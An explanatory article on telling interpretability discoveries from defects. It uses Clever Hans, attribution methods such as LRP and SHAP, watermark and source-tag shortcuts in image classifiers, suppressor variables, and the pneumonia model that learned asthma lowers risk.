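# When an interpretability finding contradicts prior knowledge: telling a discovery from a defect

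## What a surprising finding can mean

Interpretability is the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. Inspecting how a model gets its right answers can turn up something that specialists believe cannot be true. The finding may be a new fact, a fault in the model or its data, or a product of the inspection method. Machine learning researchers still use the name of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, for one version of this problem. A psychologist settled Hans's case with controlled trials.

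The horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a former mathematics teacher who showed Hans to the public free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add two fifths and a half, he tapped nine and then ten. He also gave the factors of 28, told the time and spelled words using a numbered table of letters. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of thirteen or fourteen. Many zoologists already agreed with Darwin that animal and human minds are essentially similar, and Hans seemed to confirm this. One of them, Karl Möbius, declared in a newspaper that the horse could count. Others suspected fraud and pointed to von Osten's slouch hat, or to his hand in the pocket where he kept carrots. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, reported that it had found no tricks. The commission took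 no position on whether Hans could think, but many people took its report as confirmation that he could.

Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst then alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it, so that a tired or sulky horse could not account for the difference (*Clever Hans*, 1911). With numerals on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 when he did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men also knew the total.

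So the horse needed help from somebody, and a test with large blinders showed that the help was visual. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only two of 35 (6%) when he could not. An earlier test with smaller blinders had nearly led to the opposite conclusion. In 39 of its 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he answered correctly in 72% of those 39. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which implied that Hans needed no visual signal.

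Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people bent forward very slightly to see the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number they jerked their heads up almost invisibly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for three plus four but stayed bent until the count reached fourteen, Hans tapped fourteen times.

The experts' prior beliefs about the horse were only partly right. The sceptics were right that it could not add. But Stumpf admitted that he had not expected the signal to be a movement, because he could not believe that a horse would see what a circus manager had missed, and supposed authorities thought horses had poor eyesight. The experiments showed that the horse could in fact see movements that people had missed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes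 a case, known only from a personal communication, in which prior knowledge about an animal's eyesight was correct. Rats seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences of colour, which the rat's eye can hardly register, but they were smelling the paint.

### Trained models and ways of looking into them

A trained model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) write it as ŷ = f_θ(x) in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Here x is a list of features, such as the age and existing illnesses of a patient in critical care; ŷ is the model's estimate of the target y, such as whether the patient dies; and θ is the set of parameters. Training adjusts θ on many examples with known outcomes until ŷ is close to y. In a neural network, most parameters are weights, which set how strongly each unit's activation (the number it outputs for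 a given input) affects the units in the next layer. Since no one writes the resulting rule by hand, we don't know beforehand which features it uses.

An attribution gives each feature a score that is meant to measure how much that feature contributed to an output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, or saliency map. Other researchers look inside the network for a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation.

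In an intervention, such as Pfungst's use of blinders, the researcher deliberately changes an input or an activation and measures the effect on the output. Attributions are calculated, and they can disagree with the effects that interventions measure. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the two for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. The feature ranking from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, did not match the effects measured by intervention. The comparison covered one model, one layer and one task, so it proves only that such a mismatch can happen.

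### Four readings

An attribution or circuit that contradicts prior knowledge may be an explanation artefact, meaning that the method produced the pattern and the model never learned it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs, collects reports of attributions, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches that gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Because such a network has learned nothing, running the same analysis on it is a null control, a test where the claimed effect cannot exist.

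Alternatively, the model does rely on the cue, and the cue is a shortcut. For a task that maps input features to a target, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a feature relevant if a solution of the intended kind would use it. A correlation between any other feature and the target is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The spurious correlation is present in the data and the task whether or not a model uses it. The survey's running example is a model that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but looks at the background. Such correlations can come partly from the world, since waterbirds do spend time on water, and partly from how people collected the pictures, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature. An image classifier once recognized horses by a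 source tag in a similar way.

The older definition by Geirhos and colleagues is easier to test. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but could only guess when the shapes moved to other places. At least three rules fitted the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures with the same layout could not have told these rules apart. Hans fits this definition because the questioner's head movements predicted the right answer as long as the questioner knew it, and failed to once Pfungst made sure he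 didn't.

Both definitions require someone to decide which solution was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 papers make this decision. Only 12 appealed to causality. The most common criterion, used in 44% of the papers, was whether the correlation holds on unseen data, while 18% considered whether a human would use it. That last criterion is a bad way to judge a surprising finding, because a model that had learned something new to science would fail it by definition.

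A third reading is that the association is real, and often stable, but has been misread. The cause is usually a confounder, a third factor that influences both the input feature and the label. In the waterbird example, the survey treats the bird's build and abilities as the confounder, since they determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. Many machine-learning papers call the misleading cue itself a confounder. The survey rightly advises against this, because the cue is in the model's input, while the confounder may not appear in the data at all. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. A model could predict tides reasonably well from night-time brightness, even in new data, but lighting the beach with floodlights would not change the tides.

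A surprising finding may be a discovery, meaning that it is true and prior knowledge either lacked it or contradicted it. It may be about the outside world or about the model's own computation, as when a network adds numbers by a method nobody expected.

These readings lead to different predictions.

| Reading | Randomising the weights | Removing the cue | Taking data from elsewhere | Measuring the feature without the model |
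|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation artefact | The finding stays | The output hardly changes | The finding can return with any data | No link to the label need exist |
| Shortcut | The finding disappears | The output changes and accuracy drops | Accuracy drops | A link in the original data, none in data collected differently |
| Misread association | The finding disappears | The output changes | The link holds while the same process produces it | A link that shrinks, vanishes or reverses once the confounder is held fixed |
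| Discovery about the world | The finding disappears | The output changes | The link holds | A link that survives allowance for known confounders |

Randomising the weights and removing the cue are experiments on the model, and they can only separate artefacts from everything else. A misread association and a discovery about the world may differ only in the last column, in which case experiments on the model alone cannot distinguish them. The two right-hand columns matter less for a discovery about the model's own computation, which researchers test by changing activations and checking whether the output changes as it would under the claimed computation.

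None of these tests is conclusive. Removing a cue or an internal part that the model normally relies on may leave the output unchanged because another pathway can produce the same behaviour on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* also warns against treating an unchanged output as evidence that no feature carries the effect. The comparison with random weights is often a matter of degree too, since a result can be well above chance and still no larger than the result from a random network. Because the tests are inconclusive, it matters how probable each interpretation was before testing.

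### What the model uses and what is true of the world

A model can use X even when X is not true of the world. The tide example shows this for causes, and a small calculation by Haufe and colleagues shows it even for a feature that has no connection with the target.

Let the target Y and a feature X₂ be independent, and let a second feature be X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. It gives them equal weight, although X₂ by itself carries no information about Y. Adding X₂ helps because it cancels the −X₂ term in X₁. Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor variable.

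Take Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, so that X₁ = −2 and the model outputs 1. If a researcher sets X₂ to zero in the input, the output becomes −2, which is wrong and appears to confirm the attribution that marked X₂ as important. But if X₂ rises to 5 in the world, X₁ falls with it to −4 and the output is still 1. The two interventions on X₂ therefore give opposite results about whether the model depends on it. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the notion of a model "using a feature" is unclear, and they say that Shapley values (the basis of SHAP), LIME, integrated gradients and other popular attribution methods give importance to suppressors.

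In a medical version, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age. The attribution marks age as important, and a doctor wrongly concludes that the disease is more common in older people. Removing age from the input makes the predictions worse, so the finding is not an explanation artefact, even though age alone shows no link to the disease. Age is informative only in combination with blood pressure. This is a misread association, and the researcher can identify it from the table's last column only by measuring the features together.

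*cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which even the sign of an attribution is misleading. Diabetes raises blood sugar, and so does a meal rich in carbohydrates. If a patient with high blood sugar has just eaten such a meal, the meal may explain the reading, so the model is right to lower its estimate of the chance of diabetes. Carbohydrate intake therefore gets a negative attribution, which a reader could mistake for evidence that carbohydrates protect against diabetes.

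Readers do make this step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists sentences from published applied papers, including the claim that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. No standard attribution method supports such a claim without strong further assumptions about how the data came about. A better model would not help, because with the usual training objectives even a perfect predictor contains only what follows from the probabilities of the target given the features, as Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues point out in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022). Those probabilities describe associations, so they don't establish whether carbohydrates cause or prevent anything.

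The world claim can also be true when the model claim is false. Haufe and colleagues note that image explanations often look like the output of a simple edge detector. Such a heatmap would outline a tumour with a sharp border even if the model had not used the tumour, and a radiologist would agree with it. Agreement with prior knowledge is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right. Disagreement is also weak evidence of an error, because Haufe and colleagues warn that experts may reject a correct explanation when the model has found a pattern that nobody knows yet.

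Freiesleben and colleagues attribute much of the confusion to people using the same tools for two different goals. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or norms, while a scientist trusts the model and hopes to learn from it. They recommend several rounds of audit before anyone draws conclusions about the world. This is sensible for most models, but if the audit's standard is what specialists already believe, a true discovery fails just as a shortcut does. Pfungst avoided this problem by changing what the questioner knew and what the horse could see, so he didn't have to decide beforehand what a horse can do.

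## The source tag on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised some horses by a source tag, a line of copyright text in the corner of pictures from one online collection of horse photographs. The tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object. Researchers had compared classifiers on this set for years without noticing the problem.

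The model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type than today's neural networks. It describes many small patches of a greyscale picture by their edges, summarises how the patches differ from 256 typical patterns, and combines the resulting numbers using a learned weight for each. It does this for the whole picture and again for seven parts, so a weight can apply to the bottom left quarter alone. Lapuschkin and colleagues suspect that this division and a small, rather uniform training set encouraged the classifier to rely on anything that repeatedly appeared in the same place.

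They compared it with a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The two models had similar average precision (a score for ranking the true horse pictures first) on horses, at 80.5 and 81.6 out of 100. The tag was about as common in the test pictures as in the training pictures, so a good test score did not show whether a model relied on the tag.

### Relevance propagation and the two interventions

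The heatmaps of the two models did differ. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output f(x) among the pixels. The pixel scores R_p have to add up to the output:

Σ_p R_p = f(x)

LRP starts at the output and works backwards, one layer at a time. If unit j has relevance R_j, each unit i that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to its contribution z_ij, which is typically the activation of i times the weight between the two. Unit i then adds up the shares it receives from all the units it feeds:

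R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

Suppose a unit with relevance 6 received a contribution of 2 from one unit and 1 from another. The first gets a relevance of 4 and the second gets 2, which still add up to 6. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives the heatmap. But many other ways of dividing the output would also preserve the total, so a high score on a pixel doesn't prove that changing the pixel would change the output.

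The highest scores fell on the horse and its rider for the neural network, but on the tag in the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the classifier had correctly found no horse. The classifier now reported a horse, and only the tag can explain the change because nothing else in the picture was different.

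These edits cover only a few pictures, so they don't show how often the tag matters across the whole data set. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared horse pictures with and without the tag across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag had little effect on the network. If the tagged pictures had simply been easier to classify, the network should have done better on them too.

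The tag is a shortcut by either of the definitions given earlier. It predicts the label in this collection but would be useless for horses photographed by anyone else. Relying on prior knowledge was safe here because a copyright mark is clearly not an undiscovered property of horses.

### A cue in the padding of aeroplane pictures

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them by computer, using a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). They computed a heatmap for every test picture in a class, shrank each one to 20 by 20 values, and linked it to the heatmaps most similar to it. If the model recognises the class in several distinct ways, the heatmaps fall into groups with few links between them. A matrix built from these links has an eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group and eigenvalues near zero for loosely connected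 groups, so counting the eigenvalues before the jump to larger values gives the number of groups. A person then looks at a few heatmaps from each group to work out what they have in common.

SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures. The same clustering gave only one group when applied to the photographs themselves, so the tag didn't stand out without the heatmaps.

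SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to classify horses soundly. The network accepts only square pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the others by repeating their edge pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces plain blue bands. One small cluster of aeroplane heatmaps had its highest scores on the bands at the top and bottom. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this.

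They tested the cue by filling the strips in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane", random noise the most and sky blue the least. The result with noise is weak evidence, since the network had not been trained on noisy borders and might respond badly to them whatever the picture showed. Pictures without aeroplanes are a better test. On those, plain sky-blue strips raised the aeroplane score, and strips above and below the picture raised it more than strips at the sides. The strips affected the network's output, though it did not depend mainly on them, and nobody had suspected this beforehand.

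### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In both cases a heatmap suggested the cue and an intervention confirmed it. The horse case became a standard example of heatmaps showing what a model has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, object that this conclusion needs a comparison with models that have no reason to use the tag. If heatmaps for those models also mark the tag, the heatmap for the Fisher vector classifier was right only by luck.

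Clark and colleagues took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the set. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so the watermark carried no information about the animal. The third version had no watermarks. The researchers trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the average AUC, the chance that a network rates a random dog picture as more likely to show a dog than a random cat picture (0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect).

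| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on confounded pictures used the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it was no longer correlated with dogs. Their AUC was higher than 0.79 on pictures without watermarks, probably because AUC depends only on how the pictures are ranked, and a watermark missing from every picture distorts the ranking less than one scattered at random.

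Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps with five methods, including two variants of LRP. For each heatmap, they divided the average score of a pixel in the watermark area by the average over the whole picture, ignoring plus and minus signs. A ratio of 1 means the area gets no special weight. They measured the ratio on the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

The ratio was usually close to 1 without the watermark and often near 2 with it, whichever pictures the network was trained on. Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was informative in training (confounded networks) or not (balanced networks) explained only 2% or 3%. The difference between confounded and balanced networks was in the expected direction for every method, but small. With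 the LRP variant that separates positive from negative contributions, for example, the ratio on watermarked cat pictures was 2.11 for confounded networks and 1.77 for balanced ones. A simple edge filter that doesn't use the network gave 1.79.

The 3% figure excludes the networks that had never seen a watermark. With them included, the training version explains between 8% and 31%, because these networks produced the highest ratios (3.18 in the same example). The attribution methods may not be mistaken, since the table shows that watermarks did disturb these networks, whose AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced pictures. But the result is awkward for anyone who uses heatmaps to look for shortcuts, because the strongest signal came from networks that could not have learned one.

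Clark and colleagues also reversed the coding of brightness, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures contained the same information and the networks did equally well, but Gradient SHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) and one LRP variant now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was there. This may be because LRP calculates a contribution as an input value times a weight, so an input of zero gets no relevance. Lapuschkin and colleagues had met this problem when they applied LRP to video games with black backgrounds, and they switched to another rule for the lowest layer. Zero inputs can't be the whole explanation, though, because the other LRP variant, which separates positive from negative contributions, still favoured the watermark after the reversal.

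In a second experiment, with 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. For networks that had learned to associate darkness with animals and brightness with vehicles, AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when the association was gone. Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more weight in brighter pictures for all networks, including those for which lightness had never been a clue.

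### What remains of the horse case

None of this affects the claim that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag, because the tests that cut out the tag and pasted it elsewhere didn't use a heatmap. But it does bear on how strong the heatmap was as evidence before those tests. If a method marks a watermark about equally strongly in models that exploit it and in models that don't, finding the watermark in a heatmap hardly changes the odds that the model exploits it.

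The second network from 2019 is evidence that visual prominence isn't enough to make the tag stand out in a heatmap. It received the same tagged photographs, but its heatmap fell on the horse and rider. The comparison isn't exact, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had fine-tuned the network on a later edition of the photographs, after its earlier training on ImageNet, and they used a different LRP rule for it. Clark and colleagues found that two LRP rules could give opposite results for the same pictures, so some of the difference between the 2019 heatmaps may come from the rules. The brightness effect applies less directly to the Fisher vector classifier, because its heatmaps divide a patch's relevance equally among its pixels, whatever their values, although the tag's sharp edges could still have mattered.

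One limit of the 2026 design is that it takes the absolute values of the attribution scores, which discards the direction of an effect. In a confounded network the watermark should push the output towards "dog" in most pictures, whereas in a balanced network there is no reason to expect a push towards either animal. Signed scores might therefore separate the two better than the ratio did. All the networks also shared one basic design, and Clark and colleagues used the default settings of each attribution method and did not test a Fisher vector classifier. They concede that what a network has learned can still contribute to the scores, so the results don't show that heatmaps are independent of the model. Their criticism is most convincing in the common case where someone has one trained model, one heatmap and nothing to compare them with.

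The doubt also matters more where the heatmap is the main evidence. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, compared heatmaps from programs that detect faulty products with outlines of the actual faults. One detector separated faulty from sound toothbrushes with an AUC of 0.96, but its heatmaps overlapped poorly with the faults (a similarity of about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match). Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such detectors are often right for the wrong reasons, and they blame the structure of the detectors more than the data. The poor overlap could equally mean that the heatmaps are inaccurate. For one type of detector, though, they support their conclusion mathematically. With high-dimensional data, its score comes close to the distance from the average normal picture, which would explain why ordinary wood grain outweighed the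 small holes it was supposed to find.

### Using a feature that says nothing about the label

The balanced networks raise another difficulty, because using a watermark can improve a good model's predictions even when the watermark carries no information about the label. Such a watermark would be a suppressor, like age in the earlier blood pressure example.

Using a suppressor can improve prediction greatly. Let x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, with the noise independent of the signal, so that the best predictor of the signal is x₁ − x₂. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the signal, x₁ alone accounts for only 10% of the variance in the signal, because 90% of its own variance is noise. Adding x₂ raises this to 100%. Now let the signal be 2 and the noise 5, so that x₁ = 7 and x₂ = 5. LRP assigns 7 to x₁ and −5 to x₂, which correctly sum to the output of 2. In absolute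 values, x₂ receives 5/12 (42%) of the importance, although it is not linked to the label.

A translucent watermark can work in the same way. Pixels where it covers the animal mix animal and watermark, while pixels where it covers plain background show mostly watermark. A network could use the background pixels to remove the watermark's effect from the animal pixels, even if cats and dogs carry the watermark equally often. Clark and colleagues found little support for this explanation of their heatmaps, since the balanced networks gave the watermark less weight than the networks trained without watermarks. But because the explanation is possible in principle, even a faithful heatmap that highlights a watermark does not establish a shortcut. Changing a balanced network to ignore the watermark could make it less accurate for no benefit.

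Counting how often the mark appears with each animal can distinguish the two cases. In PASCAL VOC the tag was correlated with horses, while in the balanced pictures the watermark was correlated with neither animal. The count requires no model or heatmap, but someone has to know which feature to count.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Heatmaps would be most useful for finding cues that no one has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To check what each model had learned, they added the shortcut to other pictures. They counted a model as relying on it if more than 85% of those pictures moved into the marked class, and as normal if fewer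 than 10% did. This is a more direct check than the AUCs in the cat and dog study.

The heatmaps marked the tag both in models that relied on it and in normal models. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that marked only the tag. In estimating the age of hand bones, integrated gradients (an attribution method that follows the output as the picture changes step by step from a blank one) scored 0.67 in models that relied on the tag and 0.46 in normal models, a visible difference. In identifying dog breeds, the simplest gradient method scored 0.71 in models that relied on the tag and 0.76 in normal models. With the blurred background, the methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

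Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not heard about possible shortcuts gave the faulty models a median of 4 without any explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, including heatmaps. The explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the models. Among participants who had been warned about shortcuts, only those using TCAV rejected the models, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has named in advance, so it offers little help with a cue that nobody has named.

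Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, looked for the opposite error, in which a method misses a cue that the model certainly uses. They took photographs of two bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered every picture that had one particular label, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. The birds themselves no longer predicted the label, so a network with more than 95% accuracy had to be using the alteration, and nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the area where it could appear. None of the five methods did this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in areas that made up 40% of the picture. It was better at finding watermarks in larger type, which a person would also notice without help. No method was reliable for the less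 visible alterations.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reported a more favourable result in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They criticised the similarity measures of Adebayo and colleagues as hard to interpret, and showed that heatmaps of pure noise could get almost the same scores as ideal ones. They instead trained a second classifier to judge from a heatmap whether the model behind it relied on a shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without, and kept 30 of each for the final test. The second classifier was right for 72% to 83% of heatmaps on one set of simple shapes and 99% to 100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it stayed above 98% even for pictures from other classes that did not contain the cue, in which a person would see nothing unusual.

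So heatmaps can contain information about a shortcut that people fail to see. However, the second classifier had learned from many models with the shortcut it was meant to detect. Someone who doesn't already suspect a shortcut can't assemble that training set, and drawings of simple shapes are very different from X-rays. The blue bands around the aeroplanes are still a better example of heatmaps revealing a shortcut that nobody had suspected, but one success doesn't show how many shortcuts the same procedure would miss.

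Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before applying it to the real model, by training models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and checking that the method marks that feature. The false alarms with hospital tags and watermarks are a reason to also test the method on models that ignore the feature, because a method that marks the feature in both cases cannot be used to tell which models rely on it.

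## Asthma as a sign of lower pneumonia risk

Some models are simple enough for people to read directly, without an attribution method that might mislead them. One such model learned from American hospital records of the late 1980s that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors expect the opposite, because asthma is a disease of the airways. The pattern was in the records and the model used it, so the difficulty was in interpreting the pattern, not in an artefact of the explanation.

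A project in Pittsburgh used records from the company MediQual to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used data on 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, including age, asthma, blood pressure and X-ray findings. None of the variables recorded treatment. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. When each model classed the same share of patients as likely survivors, the death rates among those patients differed by at most one percentage point between models.

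One of the eight was a rule learner, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*. It generates rules that anyone can read and delete, such as "if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program then selects a set of rules that avoids serious errors, above all predicting low risk for a patient who then dies. If the selected rules give different predictions for a patient, a vote weighted by the strength of each rule decides the result.

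*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule learned in a project Rich Caruana had taken part in assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The project's members assumed that their neural networks, the most accurate models, had learned the same thing. They could have repaired this, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The group therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but anyone could change that by editing a single weight.

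This decision may have sacrificed less accuracy than it seems. Caruana and colleagues mention a data set on which the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports the same figures from a study of 2,287 patients. Its models predicted severe complications and some intensive care admissions as well as death. Logistic regression's AUC fell from 0.83 with 800 training patients to 0.77 with 1,601, possibly because of how it selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.85, not significantly worse than the network. On the larger data set, the network's lead over logistic regression was about 0.02.

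### Reading and editing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalised additive model:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. g converts p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each term f depends on one feature and averages zero over the training patients. β₀ sets the baseline, which is about −2.2 for a death rate of 10%. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line. Caruana and colleagues built each f from many small decision trees, so it could take any shape, including sudden jumps.

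A reader can plot each term's contribution to the log odds against the value of its feature. The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If all other terms are zero, a patient of 40 has log odds of −2.2 − 0.27 = −2.47, which is a 7.8% risk of death, and a patient of 86 has a 13.6% risk. A reader also has to check the full model's terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. Caruana and colleagues kept only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

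The full model had an AUC of 0.858, or 0.854 without the pairs. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and two less readable methods, random forests and boosted trees, reached 0.846 and 0.849. On these data, at least, a readable model was no less accurate than the less readable ones.

Asthma is either present or absent, so its curve has only two points, and the point for patients with asthma is lower. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) report that the odds of death in the same data were 20% lower with asthma. If the risk without asthma is 11%, the risk with it is about 9%. The odds were also more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain and 18% lower with chronic lung disease.

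An expert can edit the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because every term averages zero, deleting one does not shift the predictions overall. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates the deletion with an interactive tool and calls it conservative, since asthma patients may actually be at above-average risk. But the zero is a placeholder, not an estimate of their risk. Other terms may also still carry part of the asthma effect, because the 46 variables include wheezing and the number of diseases a patient has, which counts asthma. Retraining without the asthma variable could shift more of the effect onto these related variables.

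### A correct prediction that would mislead doctors

Caruana and colleagues attribute the pattern to the care that asthma patients received. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. The model's low risk estimate was therefore correct for asthma patients who would get this care, but doctors were supposed to use the estimate to decide who would get it.

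Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people with asthma and 9,000 without it come to a hospital with pneumonia. With ordinary hospital care, 20% of the asthma patients and 10% of the others would die. The hospital gives all the asthma patients intensive care, which cuts their death rate to 6%, so its records contain 60 deaths among asthma patients and 900 among the others. In a model trained on these records, asthma lowers the predicted log odds of death by 0.55, although if everyone received ordinary care it would raise the actual log odds by 0.81. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, all the asthma patients go home. Assuming that care at home is no better than ordinary hospital care, at least 200 of them die instead of 60.

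New data from the same hospital would not expose the problem. As long as doctors give asthma patients intensive care, about 6% of them will die, as the model predicts. A corrected model that put their risk at 20% would look less accurate on these data. If asthma were the only feature, the correction would lower the AUC from 0.52 to 0.48. The error would show up in the data only after the hospital began sending asthma patients home. Data from elsewhere may not help either, since the real records already came from 78 hospitals. Caruana (2017) warned in a talk that even a test AUC of 0.95 does not make a medical model safe to use until an expert has examined and edited it.

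A short formula shows what is missing. For patients with features x, let r₁(x) be the risk of death with intensive care, r₀(x) the risk without it, and q(x) the share who receive it. If doctors choose the treatment only on the basis of x, a model trained on outcomes learns

q(x) r₁(x) + (1 − q(x)) r₀(x)

A doctor needs r₀(x) to decide whether a patient can safely go without intensive care. In the invented example, asthma looks protective once more than 71% of asthma patients receive intensive care, because the mixture then falls below 10%.

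With treatment records, researchers could try to estimate the two risks separately. According to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), a model retrained with the missing information would probably show asthma raising the risk. But if every asthma patient had intensive care, researchers could not estimate r₀ from the records. And if doctors chose the sickest patients for reasons that the records omit, intensive care would look less effective than it is. A causal model has to include the reasons for treatment, and much of that knowledge has to come from people who know how hospitals work.

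Asthma influences the treatment, and the treatment influences survival. Treatment is not a confounder here by the definition given earlier, because it does not influence who has asthma. A history of asthma may therefore really have lowered the risk of dying, given how those hospitals treated asthma patients. Someone who concludes that asthma patients can do without the treatment would still be misreading the association.

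### What the Pittsburgh group assumed

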